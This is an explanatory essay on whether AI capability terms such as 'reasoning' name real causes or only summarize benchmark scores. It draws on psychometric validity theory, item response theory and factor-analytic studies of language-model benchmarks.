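# Realism and instrumentalism about the latent capabilities of AI models

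## What it means to say that a model has a capability

Realists and instrumentalists disagree about what it means to say that an AI model has a capability such as "reasoning ability", "coding skill" or "knowledge of chemistry". Realists hold that such a phrase names a property of the model, which exists whether or not anyone tests for it and which causes the model's test scores. Instrumentalists treat the phrase as a tool for summarizing scores and predicting new ones, which can be useful even if it doesn't name a cause. The dispute is older than AI. Philosophers of science argued through much of the twentieth century about whether words like "electron" refer to real things, and psychologists still argue about "intelligence".

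A *model* here is an AI system such as a language model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a system as a network of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights, over millions or billions of examples, until the network predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. (A set of equations fitted to data, which statisticians also call a "model", is a "statistical model".) A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to test models. The *construct* is the attribute they hope to measure with the benchmark, as opposed to the score. *Capability* is the neutral word for what people ascribe to a model when they speak of its "reasoning" or "coding skill", whether that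 is a cause of the model's behavior or a summary of it.

### Three readings of one score

Suppose a model solves 450 of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark, and its developer announces that the model "has mathematical reasoning ability". One can read the announcement as a report, a prediction or a claim about a cause.

The weakest reading is a report that the model got 90% of these problems right, on this occasion and under this scoring rule. The predictive reading is that the model should also do well on problems nobody has yet set, such as those in next year's competition paper or the algebra in an engineer's spreadsheet, and later results can refute it. On the causal reading, "mathematical reasoning ability" names something inside the model that produced the 450 correct answers and would produce correct answers elsewhere. A score alone is not enough to support the causal reading.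 According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an inference from test results to a construct requires a theory that spells out the construct and its relations to other constructs, reasons to find the theory plausible, and test data that represent the attributes the theory ties to the construct.

A report of a model's score can be true even when the prediction based on it is false. Millière and Buckner give two common reasons. The training text may have included the benchmark's problems or close variants of them, or the model may rely on surface patterns that happen to accompany correct answers. In either case, a trivial change to the problems can lower the score. A prediction can also come true when the causal claim is false. A model might have several hundred separate procedures, one for each type of problem, that together cover everything examiners tend to set. It would pass next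 year's exam too, though no single part of it could be called "mathematical reasoning". A realist could reply that the whole collection of procedures is the ability. But any model that solves the 500 problems contains some collection of processes that solved them, so the realist would have to explain which collections count as abilities.

Low scores can also mislead, because a model may have what a task requires and still fail for an unrelated reason, such as an awkward answer format. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance from competence, and Millière and Buckner treat performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, which further findings can overturn. Realists can accept this distinction as it stands, but an instrumentalist has to restate it, perhaps as the difference between a score on one test and the scores on a much wider range of tests.

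In ordinary talk, people don't separate these readings. The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person. They expect a sharp reasoner to cope with a complicated legal case, and also to have broad knowledge and a strong memory. He notes that some studies suggest language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, so these expectations can mislead people. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a stricter analysis, on which a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

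### Shorthand or supposed entity

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl supplied terms for the difference between a summary and a cause. Many of their colleagues were behaviourists, who distrusted all talk of unobserved processes in the head. The two replied that such talk mixes two kinds of concept. An *intervening variable* is shorthand for data. The expected value of a bet, for example, is the chance of winning multiplied by the payoff, and those two numbers determine it completely. A *hypothetical construct* is an unobserved entity or process that may exist. If a psychologist says that a bet is attractive to a gambler, and means a state of the gambler that no single measurement captures, the word has "surplus meaning" beyond the data. The psychologist can then be wrong about the attraction even if every observation is recorded correctly.

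A benchmark average is plainly an intervening variable. "Mathematical reasoning ability" could be an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct, and a speaker can switch between the two meanings without noticing. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* describes a similar shift in the behaviourist term "response strength", which psychologists use to describe behaviour and then often to explain it. The shift is illegitimate if the term's meaning has not been extended beyond the description. As *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* points out, psychologists who define reasoning ability as performance on a test cannot also use that ability to explain the performance. Likewise, "The model scored 90% because it can reason" explains nothing if "can reason" means "scores about 90%".

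Realists avoid the circularity by giving the word its own referent. According to Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, they take "intelligence" to refer to something unobservable that we come to know through its causal effects on what we observe. Their opponents regard theoretical concepts as fictions, though perhaps very useful ones, and Borsboom notes that theories then lose the explanatory role for which people usually build them. Operationalism, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so two different mathematics benchmarks would measure two different abilities. Constructivists hold that the human mind constructs the attribute rather than discovering it in the test-taker.

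Freiesleben comes close to instrumentalism about language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He still defends the use of capability words because they help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

### Ability as a number in an equation

Much current research on benchmarks represents ability mathematically as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that accounts for the observed scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capability as a construct of this kind, which researchers cannot measure directly and so estimate from several benchmarks that ought to reflect it.

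The commonest formula comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. Each AI model takes the place of a pupil and each benchmark question is an "item". The two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, i.e. how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take a question with b = 1 and a = 1.5. For a model with θ = 2, the product a(θ − b) is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or 82%. For a model with θ = 0 the sign flips: exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and the probability drops to 1/5.48, or 18%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. On a flatter question with a = 0.5, the models at θ = 2 and θ = 0 would come out at 62% and 38%, and an evaluator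 would learn much less from their answers.

Researchers start from a table of right and wrong answers, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. The search assumes what psychometricians call local independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains this informally as answers to two questions varying together only because stronger test-takers do better on both. If both questions also need geometry, say, the assumption fails and a single θ no longer accounts for the answers. The scale has no zero or unit of its own, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. "θ = 2" is therefore uninformative without the other models and questions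 in the same calculation. This does not count against realism, since the zero of the Celsius scale is also a convention.

Researchers describe θ in different words. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) calls it "latent ability", meaning the ability to respond safely, since a "correct" answer there is a safe response to a prompt. *AUDITA* (2026), which tests people and models on questions about audio, calls it "overall skill level on the benchmark". *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from a simpler formula without discrimination and calls it "overall model performance". "Latent ability" sounds like a hypothetical construct and "overall performance" like an intervening variable, but the arithmetic and the practical benefits are the same under either label. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends θ over a plain pass rate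 because it puts models that answered different questions on a common scale, and an instrumentalist can accept that reason. However, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the use of such equations is hard to justify unless the latent variable is real.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, show how both readings can appear in a single study. They tested three language models in eight scientific domains. For each domain they wrote one set of questions about the facts it requires and another, of 20 to 25 questions, about the inferences. They then fitted the formula to each set separately, which gave every model a "knowledge" number and a "reasoning" number in every domain. They aimed to find the "underlying capabilities that drive" performance on much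 longer laboratory tasks, which is causal language. In one domain, where the model has to identify unknown ions in a solution by simulated experiments, the strongest and weakest models were more than 5.3 standard units of reasoning ability apart. Under the formula with a = 1, if one model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a model 5.3 units higher has a 99.5% chance. When the team predicted success on the long tasks from the two numbers and other factors, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained.

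An instrumentalist can restate all of this without losing anything, by saying that answers to short questions help to predict success on long tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues even call their second set of equations "phenomenological", a word physicists use for descriptions that leave the mechanism open. Other results in their study cast doubt on the label "reasoning ability". The team also sorted the steps in the models' written working into categories such as hypotheses, tests and evidence. The model ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of these records, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Stronger models recalled more relevant knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but their working was structured much like that of the weaker ones. Two models can therefore differ greatly on the "reasoning" parameter and still conduct an inquiry in much the same way.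 The parameter evidently tracks something that matters for success, but this is hardly reasoning in the sense used in the study's title. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle evidence better, but even a fitting name would not be evidence of what the parameter measures.

### How models differ from human test-takers

Psychologists who apply these formulas to people face an old puzzle about what the probability describes. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a man called John, whose level of intelligence gives him a 0.70 chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. This may mean that John would succeed seven times in ten if each time he saw the question as new. Or it may mean that 70% of the people at John's level always get it right and the other 30% never do, in which case the number describes a population and John's own answer is not a matter of chance. Someone could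 find out which is true only by asking John the question repeatedly and wiping his memory between attempts.

That experiment is routine with a language model, because each run can start from the same weights with no memory of the last. Ríos-García and colleagues posed their short questions at "temperature 0", a setting at which the model always takes its highest-scoring next token, so repeated attempts ought to give the same answer, apart from technical noise. A fitted probability of 82% therefore reflects how the model stands among the other models and questions in the data, not how often it would answer that question correctly if asked repeatedly. This may not suit a realist who wants θ to describe a single model.

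The larger difference is that anyone who has a model's weights can read them, copy the model exactly, edit some weights while leaving the rest alone, or train a copy further and compare it with the original. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, after which the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is causal evidence, which test scores alone can't provide, and psychologists have nothing comparable for human intelligence. However, outside researchers cannot access the weights of most commercial models, including two of the three models in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. Researchers can also read weights without understanding them. Freiesleben judges that work on interpreting models has mainly explained narrow behaviours like addition, and has not yet explained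 anything as broad as reasoning.

It is also harder to say what counts as the test-taker when testing a model than when testing most people. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights compute. They count everything around it as background conditions, including the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing among possible next tokens, and the instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message. A test score reflects the model and these conditions together, so crediting the model alone requires a further inference. Sometimes that inference is a small one. Ríos-García and colleagues ran each model inside two different "scaffolds" (programs that prompt the model and connect it to tools), and the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance.

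Realists and instrumentalists can disagree about whether a capability exists apart from the tests, so that a model could have it even if nobody had ever written a benchmark for it. They can also disagree about whether the capability causes the scores, and whether it is the same thing in different models, so that two models with θ = 2 share more than that value. Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. For example, two models might each contain a mechanism that exists whether or not anyone tests for it and that produces the model's correct answers, while the two mechanisms have nothing in common. "Mathematical reasoning" would then name a cause of each model's correct answers, but when applied to both models it would only summarize their performance.

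## Whether a capability must exist before it can be measured

Developers often write that a benchmark "measures" reasoning or coding skill. Psychologists use the same word for intelligence tests, but they disagree about what must be true for a test to measure anything. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a realist answer, the causal theory of validity, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes.

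### The causal theory

Borsboom had already reached these two conditions in his thesis by asking how measurement can fail. If nothing in the world corresponds to "intelligence", no test can measure it. If intelligence exists but differences in it don't affect the scores, the test measures something else, or nothing. For example, a benchmark might contain puzzles about rotating shapes drawn in keyboard characters. If models' scores differ only because their tokenizers split the rows of characters differently, the benchmark doesn't measure the models' spatial reasoning, even if they have it.

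Borsboom distinguishes validity from validation, the process of finding out whether a test is valid. A test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is. In his theory, a test is either valid or not, however precise it is. A thermometer that is often off by two degrees is still a valid measure of temperature, because heat makes its liquid expand. Similarly, a ten-question benchmark might be a valid but very imprecise measure of arithmetic ability.

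The conditions may be too easy to meet. A mathematics benchmark written in English is harder for models that read English badly, so differences in reading ability cause some of the differences in score. The benchmark would therefore count as a valid test of reading English. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* still requires a causal relationship, but one "of sufficient strength". That would exclude cases like this one, but it also makes validity depend on where one sets the threshold.

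The causal theory doesn't imply that reasoning, or any other capability, exists. An instrumentalist could accept the theory and conclude that reasoning benchmarks measure nothing, though their scores may still be useful for prediction. But the theory rules out a common compromise, in which people say that a benchmark measures reasoning and decline to say whether reasoning exists. Borsboom uses the example of an attitude test, and can't see how "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" could both be true.

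### What estimation assumes

In their 2003 argument for realism about latent variables, Borsboom and colleagues begin by distinguishing two uses of the term "latent variable". It can mean the symbol θ in the equations or the number calculated for each test-taker, usually a weighted sum of scores. Researchers call this number an estimate, so there ought to be something it estimates. That can't be the symbol, because researchers don't give IQ tests to learn about a symbol in an equation.

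A good fit between an equation and data doesn't establish what produced the data. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The "answers" fit a standard item response formula perfectly, although no ability had produced them.

Borsboom and colleagues' main argument concerns error. Suppose two AI models score 1.2 and 0.9 on an ability scale, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference is 0.3, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is about 0.28, the square root of 0.2² + 0.2². On the usual normal approximation, the second model has about a 14% chance of being the abler one. But the ranking can be wrong only if a correct ranking exists. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." They argue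 that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid this assumption, because a Bayesian spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of a parameter and so is certain that one of them is correct.

The argument shows that some fact must determine whether the estimate is correct, but this need not be a fact about a hidden cause. An instrumentalist can say that the correct value is the share of questions the model would answer correctly in a very large pool of similar ones. A model that solves 450 of 500 problems might solve only 87% of a million similar problems. Its score of 90% would then be three percentage points too high, and the instrumentalist can explain this error without referring to an ability. A realist will ask what makes the million problems similar. If they are similar because they all require mathematical reasoning, the instrumentalist has relied on the notion that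 the pool was meant to replace. If they are similar because the same people wrote them by the same procedure, the 87% describes performance on problems written that way, and it is unclear why anyone should expect the same rate on other problems.

A more general reply comes from empiricism. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version, science aims at theories that agree with everything observable, whether or not their unobservable parts are true. A statistical model then needs only to be "empirically adequate", not true. Borsboom and colleagues answer with two statistical models that fit the same scores equally well, one with a single latent variable and one with two that correlate. To estimate the correlation, a researcher assumes that the second model is true. If "true" means only "fits the scores", the researcher could equally assume the first, which has no correlation to estimate. Borsboom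 and colleagues find this result unenlightening, but they admit that it needn't trouble someone who never thought the latent variables were real. They conclude that realism is the natural reading of what researchers do with these methods, and they leave their opponents to work out another.

Their case against operationalism, which identifies an attribute with the procedure for measuring it, is stronger. If a test has three questions, a, b and c, then a and b together are one procedure and b and c together are another, so for an operationalist they measure different attributes. The operationalist therefore can't even state the hypothesis that all three questions measure the same thing. Operationalism also can't make sense of adaptive testing, in which a computer gives each test-taker different questions, depending on earlier answers, and places everyone on one scale. Borsboom, van Heerden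 and Mellenbergh add in *Validity and Truth* that if the construct is simply the score someone would be expected to get on the test, every conceivable test is valid, though only for its own construct.

Instrumentalists needn't identify a capability with any one test, so these objections don't apply to them. Borsboom and colleagues instead ask why instrumentalists weight the scores as they do. The weights come from a theory in which a latent variable underlies the scores, and without that theory, they say, no set of weights is better justified than another. This conclusion seems hasty, because someone who wants to predict which model will do well at a new task has a reason to prefer whichever weights predict best, even if they aren't the ones from the theory. Instrumentalists still have to explain why any weights predict well.

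Whether measurement requires realism also depends on the direction of the equations. In the standard psychological model, the scores depend on the latent variable. Sociologists often reverse this for socioeconomic status, which they compute from income, education and neighborhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status and not the other way around. Borsboom and colleagues call the first arrangement reflective and the second formative, and only the reflective one requires realism. An index that averages ten benchmarks is formative. An evaluator who fits the item response formula to the same ten benchmarks has chosen the reflective arrangement, which assumes that a latent capability causes the scores but doesn't show that it does.

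### Differences between models and causes within one

Borsboom and colleagues defend the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, but they reject the inference that a person's level of intelligence causes that person's answers. A cause has to vary along with its effect, and each person's level is constant in a standard test, which people take once.

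Borsboom and colleagues argue that the claim "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" compares Einstein with other people and doesn't explain how he got his answers. In their example, intelligence isn't one of the steps he takes to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Height varies between people but can also be varied for one person, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach a high shelf just as being taller would. Nobody has shown that a single person can likewise be moved along the dimension on which people differ in intelligence.

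A latent variable model can fit a population well even when its members differ greatly. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each simulated person had a different structure, one with a single latent variable, another with two, and so on. A model with one or two latent variables still fit the group's scores at a single moment very well, though most members didn't have that structure.

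The same limit applies to AI models. Suppose model A has a fitted ability of 1 and model B has a fitted ability of 0, and A scores higher. The fitted equation supports the claim that the difference in ability accounts for the difference in score, but not that something in A called ability helped it solve a particular problem.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that the two kinds of claim can't be fully separated. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, summarizes the objection and replies to it. Weinberger uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if an intervention that sets X to a new value changes Y. He argues that if a variable is a cause in a population, it must be a cause in some part of that population, and ultimately in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores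 must then accept that changing at least one person's intelligence would change that person's score.

Borsboom answers that a position on a latent variable is relative, like a place in a race. Vincenzo Nibali won the 2014 Tour de France, but he would have lost if he had cycled more slowly or if someone else had cycled faster. Likewise, one can lower John's position by one standard deviation without doing anything to John, by raising the population's average by that amount. His score falls too if it is also expressed relative to the population. This counts as an intervention on the latent variable, though nothing changes inside the individuals whose scores fall.

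Now suppose that A and B belong to a group of fifty models with an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Newer models replace the weakest ones until the average rises to 1, with the same spread. A's relative score drops to 0 and B's to −1, although neither model's weights have changed and A still solves exactly the same problems as before.

Borsboom's reply shows that a purely comparative reading is consistent, but few people who talk about capabilities would want it. Borsboom himself calls it unsatisfying and says that the search for "genes for intelligence" would hardly make sense if intelligence were only a matter of how people compare. On the same reading, a search for the parts of a network responsible for reasoning would make no more sense. When a developer says that a model solved a problem because it can reason, the natural meaning is Weinberger's, that the model would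 have been less likely to succeed if it reasoned worse. That claim needs evidence from changes to a single model.

### Networks and arguments in place of causes

The causal theory was a reaction against a tradition that began with a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) traces the article to an American Psychological Association task force that was drawing up criteria for publishing tests. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to say when a test measures an attribute that no single procedure defines. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations.

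Borsboom illustrates the idea with a theory in which intelligence increases with general knowledge and decreases with criminal behavior. Suppose researchers find that IQ scores correlate at 0.5 with scores on a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. These correlations match the relations in the theory, and this match is what it means for the IQ test to have construct validity. The researchers can establish the match without assuming that intelligence exists or affects the scores.

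Borsboom objects that this gives a word meaning without making it refer to anything. "Intelligence" becomes a name for whatever stands in the listed relations, and many different things could fit the list unless it is very restrictive. Some theories in physics might be restrictive enough to single out one quantity, but psychologists have what he calls "nomological sketchwork".

In 1989, Messick described validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take, rather than as a property of the test. Michael Kane later developed this into an approach that sets out the assumptions leading from a score to its use. If a model gets 90% on a medical examination and a hospital wants it to advise patients, someone has to argue that the questions cover the relevant medicine, that the model had not seen them in training, and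 that success on exam questions carries over to conversations with worried people. Each of these assumptions can fail separately. The approach suits decisions about deployment, but it leaves open what the examination measures. According to Freiesleben, Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the non-existent*, goes further than Messick and reverses the causal theory's order. She starts from the practical work of validating a measure and posits an existing attribute only when doing so is scientifically useful. This is close to instrumentalism, though it allows realism about an attribute that meets this condition.

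The philosopher Brian Hood proposed in 2009 that validity theorists should treat these accounts as complementary. According to Freiesleben, who also finds the proposal in Kane, networks provide the theory of the construct, arguments like Kane's cover how scores are used, and a causal interpretation is added where one is possible. This division of research labor works well, and a realist can accept all of it as advice on gathering evidence. But it doesn't settle cases where no causal interpretation is possible. Borsboom would say that the test in such a case measures nothing, while Zhao could still call it a valid measure. Nobody yet knows whether a causal interpretation is possible for broad capabilities of language models.

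### The dispute about language models

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues use the causal definition to argue against the common practice of giving language models intelligence and personality tests written for people. Psychologists developed and calibrated these tests on human populations. Even good evidence that an attribute causes people's scores is no evidence that the same attribute causes a model's scores, or that the model has it. For instance, a model may score well because the test puzzles were in its training data.

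Freiesleben agrees that a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model, but he keeps the human framework and gives up the causal theory. He would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number series at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write benchmarks for the narrow tasks and check that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree. They would then use a weighted average of task scores as the score for reasoning. Finally, they would check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. For instance, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. He argues that starting from a human theory keeps "reasoning" close to what people ordinarily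 mean by it.

If the correlations don't match the theory's predictions, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. One of his examples of a conflict is a language model with high reasoning scores and low working memory, but this example treats a claim about a population as if it were about an individual. The theory predicts a correlation across many test-takers, and unless that correlation is nearly perfect, a few test-takers with uneven scores are compatible with it. Only data from a population of models could contradict the prediction. A network of correlations is therefore much less useful for learning about a single model.

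He objects that the causal theory requires too much, and he puts the burden of proof on the realist. He considers three ways a realist might respond.

A realist can point to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal components that produce a model's behavior. Freiesleben replies that its findings are too narrow, based on work published between 2022 and 2025 about places such as Paris, objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition. He says these findings give realism partial support at best until someone finds a robust match between internal structures and the behavior that people associate with reasoning.

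He describes the evidence he cites fairly, but it doesn't show that broad capabilities don't exist. Given Borsboom's distinction between validity and validation, a lack of findings weakens the claim to know that a reasoning benchmark is valid, but the benchmark may still be valid. The lack of findings would be evidence that broad capabilities don't exist only if researchers had searched in a way that should have found them. A realist can also assess each capability separately. If a mechanism for addition exists and differences in it cause differences in scores on sums, a benchmark of sums measures addition, whether or not a capability for reasoning exists. Under the causal theory, some benchmarks can then be valid and others not, which seems to be a strength of the theory.

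Realists can also accept that if models have no such attribute as reasoning, benchmarks don't measure it, and people should stop saying that they do. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, given how useful capability words are. However, the causal theory restricts only claims about measurement. An evaluator could still write that models with high scores on a benchmark also tend to fill in tax forms correctly, and could even use "reasoning" as a label for the score, but could no longer say that the benchmark shows how much reasoning ability a model has. Developers would lose an important claim from their announcements, though perhaps they shouldn't have been making it.

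The realist's remaining response is to identify a capability with the behavior itself. Freiesleben answers that a model's behavior on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behavior on tasks about other people's beliefs. Without causes, the realist has only a diagram of statistical dependencies, which is much the same as a nomological network. He is right about this version of realism, but few realists would defend it. A better option, which he doesn't discuss, is to treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf, because of how its material holds together, so its fragility is neither an episode of breaking nor a separate part of the glass. We can learn about the fragility by changing the material. Harding and Sharadin's analysis, on which a capable model would reliably succeed if it tried, has a similar form. A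 realist who takes this view still has to show that something in the model's structure underlies the disposition, and that it is more unified than a list of the tasks the model passes.

### Whether correlations are enough

Borsboom argued that few terms in psychology have networks rich enough to fix their meaning. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers can do better, since it is easier to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model than to give the same people dozens of tests. Fifty benchmarks give 1,225 pairs to correlate, but all the correlations come from the same group of models. Many of these models are versions of one another or learned from much the same text, so they provide less independent evidence than an equal number of unrelated test-takers would.

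He also answers Borsboom's remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." If causal structures lie behind the scores, he says, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If there are none, agreement still partly justifies using psychological words for models. The first claim holds only when scores vary. If every model in a study has a mechanism for adding two-digit numbers and scores 100%, the mechanism causes every correct answer but produces no correlations for the network, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything.

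*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends abandoning nomological networks and judging theories by how well they explain. Whether this is necessary depends on how a capability claim will be used. Suppose that across forty models, scores on legal reasoning and coding correlate at 0.8 because larger models trained on more text do better at both. A law firm that has only the coding scores can use the correlation to choose among the forty without knowing what causes it. A developer who trains one of these models further on code, hoping to improve its legal reasoning, needs to predict the effect of that training. The plan makes sense only if coding skill contributes to legal reasoning, but the correlation would be 0.8 even if both depended only on the size of the model.

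## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists see the same pattern in intelligence tests and call it a *positive manifold*, meaning that scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained it. He and his successors developed factor analysis to study such patterns, and AI researchers now apply it to language models.

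### From a table of scores to loadings

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the models as respondents and the tasks as test items, but calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The basic equation, which statisticians call the common factor model, is

x = Lf + e

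Here x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of the model's values on k *common factors*, which are latent variables that several benchmark scores depend on. L is a table of *loadings* with p rows and k columns. Each loading measures how strongly one benchmark score depends on one factor. The last term, e, covers whatever is specific to each benchmark, such as confusing wording or an awkward answer format.

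Researchers observe only x and have to work out the loadings from the correlations. Suppose there is a single factor, the errors are uncorrelated, and the factor and the scores each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. If benchmarks for mathematics, coding and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.72, mathematics and law at 0.63, and coding and law at 0.56. A researcher who knows only these correlations can calculate the square of the mathematics loading as 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. This is also the share of the variance in mathematics scores that the factor accounts for. The shares for the three benchmarks are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

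Three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings, so they barely test the equation. A fourth benchmark gives six correlations but only four loadings, so the correlations can be inconsistent with a single factor. For larger tables, a computer finds the loadings that most closely reproduce the correlations, and fit indices measure how close they come. In an exploratory analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor. A confirmatory analysis is a stricter test of a theory because the researcher decides beforehand which loadings are zero.

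Principal component analysis looks similar to factor analysis but only re-describes the scores. It replaces them with weighted sums, called components, starting with the one that varies most from model to model. With as many components as benchmarks, it can reproduce any table of scores exactly, so no result could count against the method. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns points out that it amounts to the factor equation with e set to zero, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the components. In the example above, the first component would account for 76% of the variance, while the common factor accounts for 65%, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable. An instrumentalist can readily use components because they are just summaries of the scores, whereas a common factor could be a cause of them.

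### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the earliest factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. It was small, covering 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and named them comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning.

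They chose these names by looking at the tasks with high loadings, but not all of the tasks suit the names. Grade-school mathematics fits the reasoning factor, on which it loaded at 0.96. But a task of recognizing toxic comments also loaded on that factor at 0.83, while questions from the law school admission test, which the team had classed as reasoning, loaded at only 0.46. The factor model also fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The team had expected a poor fit with so few AI models.

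*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73, whereas human ability tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac had planned a confirmatory analysis based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, with a general factor above four narrower ones for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. This analysis failed because some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. They then explored the data and settled on a model with a general factor for all 12 tests and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The model fit acceptably after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the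 variance.

The names of the tests can be a poor guide to how strongly their scores correlate. Knowledge of law and ethics correlated with knowledge of health at 0.98. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same test of elementary mathematics. These sets were short and therefore imprecise, but the usual correction for imprecision raises the figure only to about 0.44. Kearns points out that if one mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another than with a history quiz, there is no evidence for a mathematical capability in particular, as opposed to being good at benchmarks.

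The pattern persists with newer models and harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, programming and work in a computer terminal. They found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 to 0.94. But a factor is general only with respect to the tests analyzed. When the same team gave ten models visual puzzles that required completing a grid of shapes, the scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an analysis with more tests of this kind could yield a weaker general factor.

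A general factor may also be only one of several good descriptions of benchmark scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They preferred a structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. They tested it by predicting held-back answers, measuring accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their preferred structure reached 0.95, but so did one with six unrelated factors and no general factor. A general factor alone reached 0.90. The argument for including a general factor is that six unrelated factors leave the correlations between benchmarks unexplained. In every structure, some questions were more strongly correlated than the factors could account for.

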